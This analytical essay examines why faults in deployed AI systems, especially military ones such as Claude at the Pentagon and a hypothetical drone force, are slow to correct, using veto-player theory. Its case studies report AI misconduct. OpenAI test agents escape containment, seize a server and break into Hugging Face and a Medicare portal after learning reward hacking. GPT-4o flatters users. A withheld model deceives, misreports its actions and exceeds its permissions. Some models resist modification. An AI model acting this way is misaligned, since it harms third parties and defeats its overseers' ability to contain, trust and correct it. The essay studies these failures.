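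ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why it does it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers, as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

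After the September ruling, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but the government-wide ban remains blocked. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the majority has turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

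Castro thinks Congress should write such limits into law rather than leave them to a cabinet secretary or a chief executive. A law would bind both sides and keep either from changing the terms under pressure. It would also make a badly chosen limit hard to change, since the House, the Senate and the president would all have to agree.

### Who could alter or disable the deployed model

No party disputed before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that Anthropic's part in deploying Claude ends when it hands over the model. After that, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down Claude, or see what the department asks it. This evidence contradicted Michael's fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. The government version contains a monitor that records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene.

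The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly change a model's behaviour before delivering it. This is harder to rule out, but the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it for use, and Judge Lin found nothing in the record to explain why those tests would miss such a change.

The worry can also arise without secrecy. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so a model might refuse one in the middle of an operation without anyone at the company doing anything. In a similar case in 2025, an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more generally that a vendor able to withhold,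 alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

That concern is reasonable but hard to confine to one company. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In California, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other black-box model. The Pentagon would face the same uncertainty with any replacement for Claude.

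The facts used to answer the charge of sabotage also make a fault in Claude harder to correct. A deployed Claude is static, so changing it means training a complete replacement, which the department then has to test and install. Both Anthropic, which trains the replacement, and the department must therefore consent. If they do not agree, the existing model stays in service.

### A veto and a slow exit

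Hegseth's phrase "veto power" only partly fits Tsebelis's definition. Anthropic could refuse to let the department use Claude for two purposes, but it had no veto over the purposes themselves, because the military could lawfully pursue them with another company's model.

Bypassing Anthropic took time, however. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove the company's products from all its systems. ETV Bharat described the appeal ruling of 25 September as allowing the Pentagon to continue the removal, so the work was apparently unfinished 204 days after the order. Technical difficulty may not explain the whole delay. Judge Lin's March injunction suspended one of the two designations, although it expressly left the department free to switch suppliers.

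Other agencies were much faster, presumably because they had built less of their work around the model than the Pentagon had. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude immediately, and the Treasury had no Anthropic models available by the end of the following week. Some contractors had more work to do, because they had built Claude into products they sold to the government. Their trade associations told the court that members would have to re-engineer these products to keep their military contracts.

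Dependence of this kind keeps existing behaviour in place for a while, even though nobody has the right to refuse a change. If replacing the faulty model on the coast took 180 days and the drones stayed in service, they would keep firing at an effective threshold of 70 throughout that time, as they would under a veto. More money or more engineers may shorten a slow replacement, but they would not overcome a principal's refusal to sign, which has no end date.

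### Refusing a use and refusing to retrain

Suppose the supplier of the coastal drones forbids any firing without a human's approval. If the two governments comply, they raise the threshold to 100 and a person checks every boat. If they refuse, they have to find another model. Either way, the supplier's objection does not keep the drones firing at the current threshold of 70.

The supplier might instead permit every lawful use but refuse to retrain the model, perhaps because the work is unprofitable or because it wants a better contract. The drones would then keep the inflated scores. The governments might still raise the setting, if the model ranks the boats correctly, or withdraw the drones. If neither is possible or acceptable, the fault remains. Of the two refusals, only the refusal to retrain preserves the existing behaviour.

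Anthropic's refusal preserved the two prohibitions in its terms, which limited how Claude could be used. In the part of the dispute that Judge Lin describes, the company never declined to correct a fault, so the dispute is weak evidence that suppliers prevent faults from being corrected. An "any lawful use" clause in the Pentagon's new contracts takes away a supplier's power to forbid a use, but it does not by itself oblige anyone to retrain a model. The department could therefore win every argument about use and still need the supplier's consent to retraining, the correction that matters most.

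### Veto players inside the supplier

A company's consent may depend in turn on its staff. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied Tsebelis's theory to the militarisation of AI in the United States and identified three veto players: the government, the management of AI organisations and their employees. He described the status quo as one in which AI researchers mostly did not work on autonomous weapons. The government and some managers wanted to change this, but a significant group of employees did not agree. His main example was Google, where 3,000 employees signed a letter in April 2018 against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

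Belfield asked whether collaboration would become widespread among the leading laboratories, and the consent of employees in general may well matter for that. But a single force needs only one supplier with enough willing engineers. Belfield also attributed employees' power to the shortage of people with their skills, and expected the supply to grow. In March 2026, some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, in their personal capacities. OpenAI had already announced its agreement with the Pentagon, so it evidently had not needed their consent.

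If engineers do have a veto, its effect depends on when they use it. Before a force exists, their refusal helps to keep it from being built, which is what the Google employees wanted. Once the drones are on the coast, the same engineers may be the only people who can retrain the model, so if they refuse on principle to work on weapons, the drones will keep using the model they have.

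## What it takes to change a deployed AI system

Even after everyone whose consent is required agrees to a correction, someone still has to carry it out, so a faulty force may go uncorrected for weeks even if nobody vetoes the fix. One way to estimate this technical delay is to look at companies that run their own AI and can change it without anyone else's consent. OpenAI has published dated accounts of several such changes. None involved an AI-operated force, and a chatbot or research model is much easier to reach than a drone at sea.

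A correction usually has five steps. Someone notices the fault, and engineers look for its cause. They then retrain the model or roll it back to an earlier version, test the result, and put it into service. An owner in a hurry may skip looking for the cause, as OpenAI did in 2025.

### A rollback in five days

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see the problem. Late that night they changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which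 took about 24 hours.

Sunday's change was a reconfiguration. Monday's rollback replaced the model's parameters with an older set, which required no training. On 2 May, OpenAI was still investigating the cause of the problem. Its early assessment was that several changes had each looked good alone but had combined badly. One of them was a new reward signal, a score that training uses to make some answers more likely than others. This signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

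The tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases had missed the fault because none of them measured sycophancy. The model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The second government on the coast could make a similar mistake, since it judges the drones by how many raids get through and not by how many harmless boats they fire on.

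A rollback requires an earlier version that behaved well. The coastal force has one, because its fault arrived with an update. If the fault had appeared because local fishermen bought faster boats that the software classified as raiders, every earlier model might have had it too. OpenAI also ran GPT-4o on servers it could reach at any time, whereas someone would have to load the old model onto each of the force's drones, perhaps after the further testing that Pentagon rules can require.

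### When noticing takes longest

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards and meant to keep the models off the internet. The models were running as agents that could use software tools over many steps. Some agents reached the internet and looked for the answers to the test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

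| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | Staff discover that agents have taken over an internal server, and rebuild it |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
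| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | After another alert, staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents with the attack |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
| 29 July | Staff find and shut down one more version from the same family |

The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came eight days after the first break-in. After the alert, staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests and ten days to find the last version still running. These times are short by government standards, but they cover only containing the models, which OpenAI had not yet corrected.

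Two earlier decisions prolonged the problem, and neither involved a veto. On 27 June, staff could have stopped the test but decided they did not need to. On 5 and 6 July, they closed the security holes that the agents had used but did nothing about the agents' conduct. The agents found another way out less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, which shows that even a prompt correction can fail to last when the owner mistakes the cause of the fault.

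To find the cause, OpenAI had to go back over millions of records of the models' work. It published its explanation on 26 August, five weeks after it connected the agents with the attack. During training, agents had sometimes cheated, for example by copying a hidden reference answer, and been rewarded for it. Cheating therefore became more likely, and it increased over the training runs that produced the main model. In a test designed after the incident, ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could cut a model's tendency to attack outside systems by more than a factor of 100. This suggests that reconfiguring a system can achieve a great deal before anyone retrains the model, although OpenAI was testing its own product.

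The company has also promised to clarify who may pause or end a run. Under its new procedure, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A single company needed this rule even though it had no rival authority to persuade.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Most of what is public about the earlier warnings and the later response therefore comes from OpenAI.

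Another intrusion took much longer to discover. On 18 June, an OpenAI model that was looking up Australian health spending got past the access controls on a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal held aggregated figures and that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, during a review it had begun partly because of the Hugging Face attack (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*). It told the Australian government on 10 September.

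Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog's compilation of press reports and company statements, puts the delay at 84 days, with roughly eight weeks passing before OpenAI noticed the intrusion and almost four more before it told the Australians. The company has said it wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared its early findings sooner. Its email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and the agency that received it took until 15 September to alert Australia's signals directorate.

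For a force with several principals, the weeks between discovering a fault and disclosing it matter most, because a principal cannot ask for a correction until it knows about the fault. If one ally operates the drones and sees their records first, weeks may pass before the other learns of a fault and the two can discuss whether to correct it. A longer investigation might also give the operating ally a respectable reason to say nothing.

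### Letting AI do the retraining

Retraining is slow partly because researchers have to think of a method, try it, and check whether it made the model worse in other ways. AI may soon do much of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small, openly available models. Two of the three authors were at Anthropic, one of them on a fellowship.

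| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's stated belief at the expense of the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that a user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something that it privately treats as false |
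| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal and neglects what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

The inflated scores on the coast most resemble the last of these, although all ten concern language models and not software that classifies boats.

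Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, write a training program, and run it on the model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on three to five safety tests. For each test, it calculated the share of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score that the training had closed. It combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one test unimproved. It also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

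For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on another safety test that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

For comparison, 28 human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, proposed methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck probably inflated it. It is harder to dismiss the difference in cost, which was about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher.

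The experiment closest to a real correction used a much larger model. The weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve all ten behaviours together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the retrained model scored 65 percent on a simulated audit of its behaviour, against 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. If results like this hold up, retraining could take only days for some faults. The owner would still have to notice the fault and test the new model.

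Anthropic's own post about the study has the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The narrower claim about "well-characterized" failures is safer, because agents need a test that measures their progress. The team did not check whether the gains last after a lot of further training on other tasks. The team's monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score. None of the reported methods came from those attempts.

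*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns of errors that neither humans nor agents notice. Some alignment research produces results that are hard to judge, so an automated programme could deliver a convincing but false assurance that a model is safe. The coastal fault looks easier to judge, because engineers can compare scores with outcomes. But in the cases that matter most, when the drones sink a boat and nobody survives, it may be impossible to establish whether the boat was hostile.

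### A model that its owner could not get right in time

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. No outside authority had blocked the release. OpenAI had the model, the engineers and a strong commercial reason to fix these problems, but could not meet its own standard by the planned date.

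Deception was also among the failures that Anthropic's agents reduced, but the model they worked on had only two billion parameters, and they could retrain it in half an hour. Astra was meant to carry out long tasks with little help. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only during days of such work, because each experiment takes longer. It is unclear how long OpenAI spent trying to correct Astra, so the episode is no basis for estimating how long a hard correction takes. It does show that a company with sole authority over a model may still be unable to correct it.

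Cancelling a release is also easier than replacing a model in service. OpenAI's customers could keep using the existing model, which had passed its tests. If an attempt to retrain the coastal drones failed in the same way, the existing model would be the faulty one that the retraining was meant to fix.

### Why a correction rarely changes one behaviour alone

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports one improvement in Astra. According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model was less prone to "laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard. This may be connected with its other faults, since a model that rarely gives up might use forbidden methods more often, but for Astra this is a guess. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI found that agents became more likely to break out of bounds the longer they worked on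 a task. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

Such side effects generally occur because many of a model's behaviours depend on the same parameters. Training that adjusts those parameters for one purpose can also change behaviours that the engineers were not thinking about.

In the best-known demonstration, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the answers did not mention. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a set of questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers, such as malicious advice or claims that AI should enslave humans, about 20 percent of the time. The original model gave practically none. On a larger set fixed in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6 percent. The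 effect disappeared when the training examples instead showed users asking for insecure code for a security class, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it.

Later work has confirmed that the damage is broad but uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules and found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They did find that a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training gave some indication of how well it would behave on them afterwards. Engineers might one day use such signals to warn principals about side effects, but the signals are far from a guarantee.

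These experiments trained models to do something bad, whereas a correction trains them to do something better. They show that the effects of narrow training can spread, but not that corrections usually cause harm. Consistency training, which teaches a model to respond in the same way when irrelevant details of a request change, provides more direct evidence. It can reduce sycophancy, but Chen and colleagues cite research by Africa and Mani which found that it can also reinforce misaligned tendencies that a model already has. The human proposals in Chen and colleagues' own study provide further evidence. To score above zero, a proposal had to improve results on every safety test without clearly damaging the model's general abilities, and no human proposal did so for three of the seven failures.

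Engineers can reject a retrained model if it does worse on the behaviours they measure, but this check does little to protect behaviours that nobody thought to test. In tests, some models have also acted to avoid modification, which is another reason to examine a retrained system carefully.

### A reason to refuse

Retraining can have side effects, which strengthens the second government's objection that a retrained model might protect its ports less well. A principal satisfied with the rest of a force's conduct could admit the fault and still refuse retraining for that reason. This is an inference, since no published case shows a government doing so.

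The threshold example shows how much difference this could make. Without the service's veto, the executive (ideal 80) and the legislature (ideal 95) could agree to raise the threshold from 75 to any setting below 85. Now suppose that only retraining can move the threshold, and that it has a 10 percent chance of causing a side effect which both of them consider as bad as 20 points on the threshold. If they judge risks by their average cost, every change now costs an extra 0.1 × 20 = 2 points. In symbols, with s for this extra cost, veto player i accepts a new threshold x only if

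|x − pᵢ| + s < |q − pᵢ|

The executive is 5 points from its ideal today, so it will now accept only thresholds within 3 points of 80. The winset shrinks to 77–83. If the chance of the side effect is 25 percent, the expected loss is 5 points, and the executive will refuse even a move to 80, its own ideal. The legislature would still accept anything above 80, because the present threshold is much further from its ideal. So the veto player with the least to gain from the change decides how safe the retrained model must be.

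A reluctant principal would have a weaker argument against rolling back to an older model, which has a record in service, or against changing a setting without altering the model. The principals might even approve such steps in advance. But if the problem can only be fixed by retraining, more testing is the obvious way to reduce the risk, and testing takes time. The executive can always ask for another round. The legislature may suspect the executive of stalling, but this would be hard to prove, since a cautious executive would ask for the same tests.

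## How a fault becomes the default and stays there

The drones keep firing at a threshold of 75 while the executive asks for another round of tests. So far the example has started from that number. Suppose instead that the service, the executive and the legislature authorised a threshold of 90 when they fielded the force. The alternative at the time was to have no drones, which all three thought was worse, so even the service, whose ideal is 70, agreed.

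The drones' success in deterring raiders can create a fault by lowering the effective threshold from 90 to 75 without anyone changing the setting or the software. When the engineers calibrated the software, the boats with a score of 90 included nine hostile ones for every harmless one. Suppose raids then fall to a third of their former number while fishing continues as before. If raiders and fishermen still look and move as they did, there are now three hostile boats at that score for every harmless one, so the chance that such a boat is hostile is only 75 percent. If raids fall to a sixth, the ratio is 1.5 to 1 and the chance is 60 percent.

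An update can cause the same fall, as the supplier's new model did in the two-government case. A model may also have picked up a fault in training that shows only in use. If the raiders in its training examples often turned sharply, it might treat any sharp turn as a sign of attack. If fishermen seldom turn sharply in calm weather, tests run in calm weather would miss this fault, much as OpenAI's release tests missed GPT-4o's flattery.

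A law's effect can also change when the world around it changes, which the political scientists Hacker and Pierson call drift. One of their examples is the federal minimum wage, which inflation erodes while the number in the statute stays the same. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, call drift a ubiquitous form of policy change in America's gridlock-prone politics. They use the word to cover both the change and the failure to respond to it. For an AI-operated force it helps to separate the two, because the threshold fell without anyone's consent but raising it again takes the consent of all three bodies.

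### Small faults and large ones

How much the three can correct depends on how far the threshold has fallen. The table uses the same ideal points as before: 70 for the service, 80 for the executive and 95 for the legislature.

| Threshold after drift | Settings all three would accept | Can they restore 90? |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | none | No |
| 75 | none | No |
| 60 | above 60 and below 80 | No |
| 50 | above 50 and below 90 | No, but they can come close |
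| 40 | above 40 and below 100 | Yes |

Two of the three bodies prefer 75, the result of the fault, to the 90 they approved. The service refuses any increase from 75, and the executive would refuse to go back to 90 because 75 is 5 points from its ideal and 90 is 10 points away.

At 60, as before, the service wants an increase, but only to a level below 80. At 40, it is 30 points from its ideal and would accept 90, which is 20 points away. Below 50, the service prefers the original agreement to the fault, and so do the others.

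The three might still not return to 90, because it is nobody's first choice. If the service makes the proposal after a fall to 40, it can offer 70, which both of the others prefer to 40. The executive would offer 80 and the legislature 95, and either offer would also pass. All three results lie in the core, so whichever one they adopt will stay. A large fault therefore reopens the original bargain, and the right to propose, which makes no difference at 75, can now change the result by up to 25 points.

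A larger fault can leave the legislature better off. If the threshold falls to 75, it stays there, 20 points from the legislature's ideal. If it falls to 60, the legislature can propose a setting just under 80 and end up about 15 points from its ideal. This comparison leaves out the fishermen who die before the correction, and a legislature that hears from their families would be unlikely to consider the result an improvement.

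### Is correction hardest when it is most needed?

If need means distance from what the principals authorised, the table contradicts the claim. The three principals cannot correct a fall of 5 or 15 points, but they can partly correct a fall of 30 and fully correct a fall of 50. Lock-in is strongest for faults that some principals can tolerate and weakest for faults that harm them all.

The claim is stronger when the harm falls mainly on one principal. Suppose two allied governments share the force, and the software gives high scores to a type of fishing boat that only one of them has. That government may be losing citizens every week. The other suffers no harm and still has its usual reason to worry about what a retrained model would do. If the deaths doubled, the first government would want the correction more, but the winset would not grow because the second would be no more willing to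 sign. Payment could change that, but the second government could demand a high price.

War could make a fault useful to someone who disliked it in peacetime. Suppose the raids become so dangerous that the service's ideal point falls from 70 to 55. The core then runs from 55 to 95, so the three can no longer correct a fall to 60, which they could partly correct before. After a fall to 40, the service would accept nothing above 70, although in peacetime it would have agreed to 90.

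More raids also change the effective threshold. If raids are three times as common as when the engineers calibrated the software, 27 of the boats that score 90 are hostile for every one that is harmless, and the effective threshold rises to about 96.4. The drones then ask for permission more often than anyone intended, when the people who answer are busiest. The service and the executive would gladly return to 90. The legislature, whose ideal is 95, would accept nothing below about 93.6, so the need for its consent can preserve excessive caution too.

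But war does not always divide the principals. If the drones began to sink the service's own patrol boats, the service would probably be the first to ask for a higher threshold. Whether an emergency makes a fault harder to correct depends on whom it harms, and that could vary between faults in the same war.

### Room to move inside the core

Tsebelis uses the core to explain why some courts and agencies have so much freedom. When a court interprets a statute, the legislature can in principle overrule it by passing a new law. But if the court's reading lies inside the core, the veto players can't agree on a replacement. The court can therefore choose any reading in that range without being overruled, and a wider core gives it more readings to choose from.

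He credits Hammond and Knott's *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?* (1996) with the same argument about agencies. In their model, several institutions make policy together, and their disagreements let officials play them off against each other. On the coast, an official who set the threshold could pick any number from 70 to 95, and the three bodies could not agree to change it. If the service lost its veto, the range would shrink to 80–95.

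Tsebelis cites several studies that fit this account. Alivizatos found that judges are most active in countries with many veto players. Bednar, Ferejohn and Garrett found that the European Court of Justice became less active after governments in the Council of Ministers gave up their individual vetoes. Lohmann found that Germany's central bank was more independent when opposing majorities controlled the two chambers of parliament.

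Tsebelis's American examples, which include school desegregation and reproductive rights, are weaker. The Supreme Court based those rulings on the Constitution, so Congress could not have reversed them with an ordinary law, even unanimously. Tsebelis says that a court which interprets the constitution counts as an additional veto player.

Clinton et al. (2014) provide some indirect support from a survey of American federal executives. They found that Congress has less influence relative to the White House when more of its committees oversee an agency. Committees are not veto players in Tsebelis's sense, but the result suggests that adding overseers can weaken the body they belong to.

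Moe and Caldwell object that agencies in systems like the American one have less freedom because the laws that govern them are so detailed. Tsebelis replies that veto players who expect to disagree later try to write their bargain into the law while they can, and write something vague if they cannot agree on the details. Detailed rules would do little about drift on the coast, though. A directive could fix the setting at exactly 90, and the setting would still comply with it after raids had fallen to a third of their former level. The principals would need a rule about how often the drones must be right, and somebody to keep checking that the drones meet it.

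The AI does not have to plan any of this. Courts and officials choose their positions, and a clever official may know exactly how far the principals will let her go, but the drones' software need not model its principals at all. Whether the three bodies can agree on a correction depends only on where the threshold has ended up, so a fall to 75 is as hard to reverse by joint decision as if an official had chosen it. Tsebelis wrote about people, so applying his argument to unintended drift is an inference from its logic.

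An official who wants to keep her freedom will stay inside the core, but nothing confines drift to it. The threshold may drift below 70, and then the service will want it raised too. In that respect, a drifting force is easier to control than a determined agency.

Over time, however, the principals would remove the faults that all of them dislike and leave the ones that suit at least one of them. After several years, most of the remaining faults would be convenient for somebody with a veto. An outsider might wrongly conclude that the AI had learned to please the service, or that the service had arranged the faults.

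### Why a promise to undo drift would fail

The three bodies might see the danger in advance and promise one another to reverse any drift. Callander and Krehbiel (2012), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, explain why such a promise is hard to keep. Their model has two periods and a legislature in which three members matter: the median member, who proposes, and one member on each side, both of whom must consent. The outcome of a policy is the policy itself plus a shock:

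x = p + ω

Here p is the policy, x is the outcome and ω is the shock. The shock is zero in the first period. In the second it is either +γ or −γ, with equal probability, and everyone sees which before voting. Each member's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and that member's ideal. The main results also assume that the outcome still lies between the two outer members' ideals after either shock.

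If the legislature can only set policy directly, no bill passes in either period, even though the shock moves the outcome. One of the outer members always gains from the shock and refuses to reverse it. Before the shock, all the members could gain from a deal to cancel it, because squared losses make large swings especially harmful. But nobody can rely on such a deal, since whoever benefits from the shock will break it.

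Callander and Krehbiel's solution is to give an agency permanent authority to adjust the policy. Suppose the threshold on the coast starts at 90 and may drift 5 points either way. Under their formula, with the service and the legislature as the two outer members, all three bodies would agree in advance to an office that held the effective threshold at any fixed value between about 88.9 and 90.3. Once the office exists, a body that regrets the arrangement cannot abolish it alone, because the consent requirement that would otherwise have protected the fault now protects the correction.

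A bargain is easier to reach before the shock, when nobody knows who will gain, than afterwards, when somebody benefits from the fault and has reason to defend it. If all three bodies already expected a drop of exactly 5 points, the service would demand a better bargain, and the acceptable range would fall to between about 87.1 and 87.7. The legislature would have to concede part of the drift in advance. Callander and Krehbiel also find that legislators who control the agenda usually use delegation to gain something at the others' expense, so in practice the agency removes only part of the fluctuation.

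### Why a temporary fix can fail

Suppose the drones' scores look unreliable, and someone proposes a threshold of 95 until engineers have retrained the model. The service may think this sensible for the next month and still refuse, because the legislature has always wanted 95 and could veto a return to the old setting when the month is over.

Dziuda and Loeper (2011), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, model this problem with two players who repeatedly choose between two policies, with no final period. The players' preferences shift at random from period to period. One player always leans further towards the first policy than the other, but they often want the same thing. They can change the current policy only if both agree, and whatever they choose becomes the default for the next period.

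In these conditions each player votes for its preferred default more often than its present preferences justify. In one numerical example, the players' preferences conflict in 34 percent of periods, but their votes conflict in 77 percent. A player who expects many disagreements cares more about the default, because the default stays in force when the players disagree. It therefore defends its favoured policy more stubbornly, which produces more disagreements and leads the other player to do the same.

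If the players are patient enough and their preferences are far enough apart, they almost never agree, even though there are always some periods when both would prefer the same policy. In the published version, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) add that even players with very similar preferences can reach complete gridlock if they are patient enough. The bias disappears when a rule fixes the default in advance, regardless of what the players chose last time, because today's vote then does not affect tomorrow's bargaining position.

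This implies that the core understates how much an AI-operated force may resist correction. The core contains the settings that somebody would defend on their present merits, but Dziuda and Loeper's players also reject changes that both currently prefer. Their result may exaggerate the problem for the coast, because their players choose between two policies and have no room to compromise, while the three bodies can bargain over a whole scale of thresholds. Still, armed forces and legislatures last a long time, and a body that expects to argue about the drones for twenty years has good reason to protect the default.

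### Waiting for someone else to pay

At 40, all three bodies want the drones corrected, so the winset is large. They may still wait if the correction is expensive and the one that gives in has to pay for it. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen 1989) studies this problem in governments with large budget deficits. Two groups agree that taxes must rise, but the group that concedes will pay more than half of the increase. Until one concedes, the debt grows and the government relies on harmful ways of raising money, such as printing it. Each group knows how much the delay hurts its own members but not how much it hurts the other group.

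The result is a war of attrition, in which each group tries to outlast the other. A group keeps waiting as long as the chance that its opponent is about to concede, multiplied by what it would gain from that, exceeds what it loses by waiting. The standoff depends on uncertainty about which group suffers more from the delay. If both groups knew, the one that suffers more would concede at once, since it could not hope to win.

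Suppose two allied governments agree that their drones should be grounded for retraining, but each wants the other to provide patrol ships in the meantime, at an extra cost of $30 million. The fault costs each government $1.5 million a week in compensation and lost fishing. Each will wait another week if it thinks the chance that the other gives in during that week is above 1.5/30, or 5 percent. If the ships cost $60 million, the threshold falls to 2.5 percent. If the ships cost $30 million but the fault costs each government $3 million a week, it rises to 10 percent. If the governments share the cost of the ships equally, neither gains by waiting, and they can ground the drones immediately.

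In Alesina and Drazen's model, the parties agree sooner when a fault does more harm, and later when the repair bill is split more unequally. Anything that makes the delay less painful can also prolong it. Their example is indexation, which protects wages and savings against inflation and so weakens the pressure to end it. Generous compensation for fishermen's families on the coast would be decent, but it might likewise make it easier for a government to keep waiting.

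History suggests that political deadlocks sometimes end with time after argument has failed to end them. In France, Prime Minister Poincaré's successful programme of 1926 looked much like the one that had failed in 1924. In Germany in 1923, the deadlock ended after an enabling act let the government adopt measures by decree, which in Tsebelis's terms removed veto players.

In *Who Adjusts and When?* (2006), Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi later tested the idea on a large sample of countries. They found that governments were more likely to stabilise their budgets during a crisis, which counts against the claim that agreement is hardest when most needed. They also found that stabilisation was more likely when the executive faced fewer constraints, which supports the claim that requiring consent slows correction. Both findings concern deficits and inflation, which a government can usually observe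 much more easily than a bias in a drone's scores.

### Not knowing who will gain

A principal may also refuse a correction that would have helped it, because it cannot tell beforehand whether it will gain. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, show how this can happen even when voters are rational, do not mind risk and know exactly how many people will gain. In their example, 40 percent of voters already work in the sector that a reform will help. The other 60 percent work in the sector that it will hurt, but a third of them will switch sectors and gain as well. Winners gain 0.2 each and losers lose 0.2 each, so 60 percent of all voters end up better off.

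The reform still fails, because nobody in the larger group knows who will be able to move. Each member has one chance in three of gaining 0.2 and two chances in three of losing 0.2, for an expected loss of about 0.067. All 60 percent therefore vote no, including the third who would have gained.

Fernandez and Rodrik can also construct examples of reforms that pass and then turn out to be unpopular. But voters learn how they fare under a reform only if it passes, so they can repeal one they dislike but will keep rejecting one they would have liked. This may explain why businesses in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey showed little enthusiasm for trade reforms beforehand and defended them strongly once they were in place.

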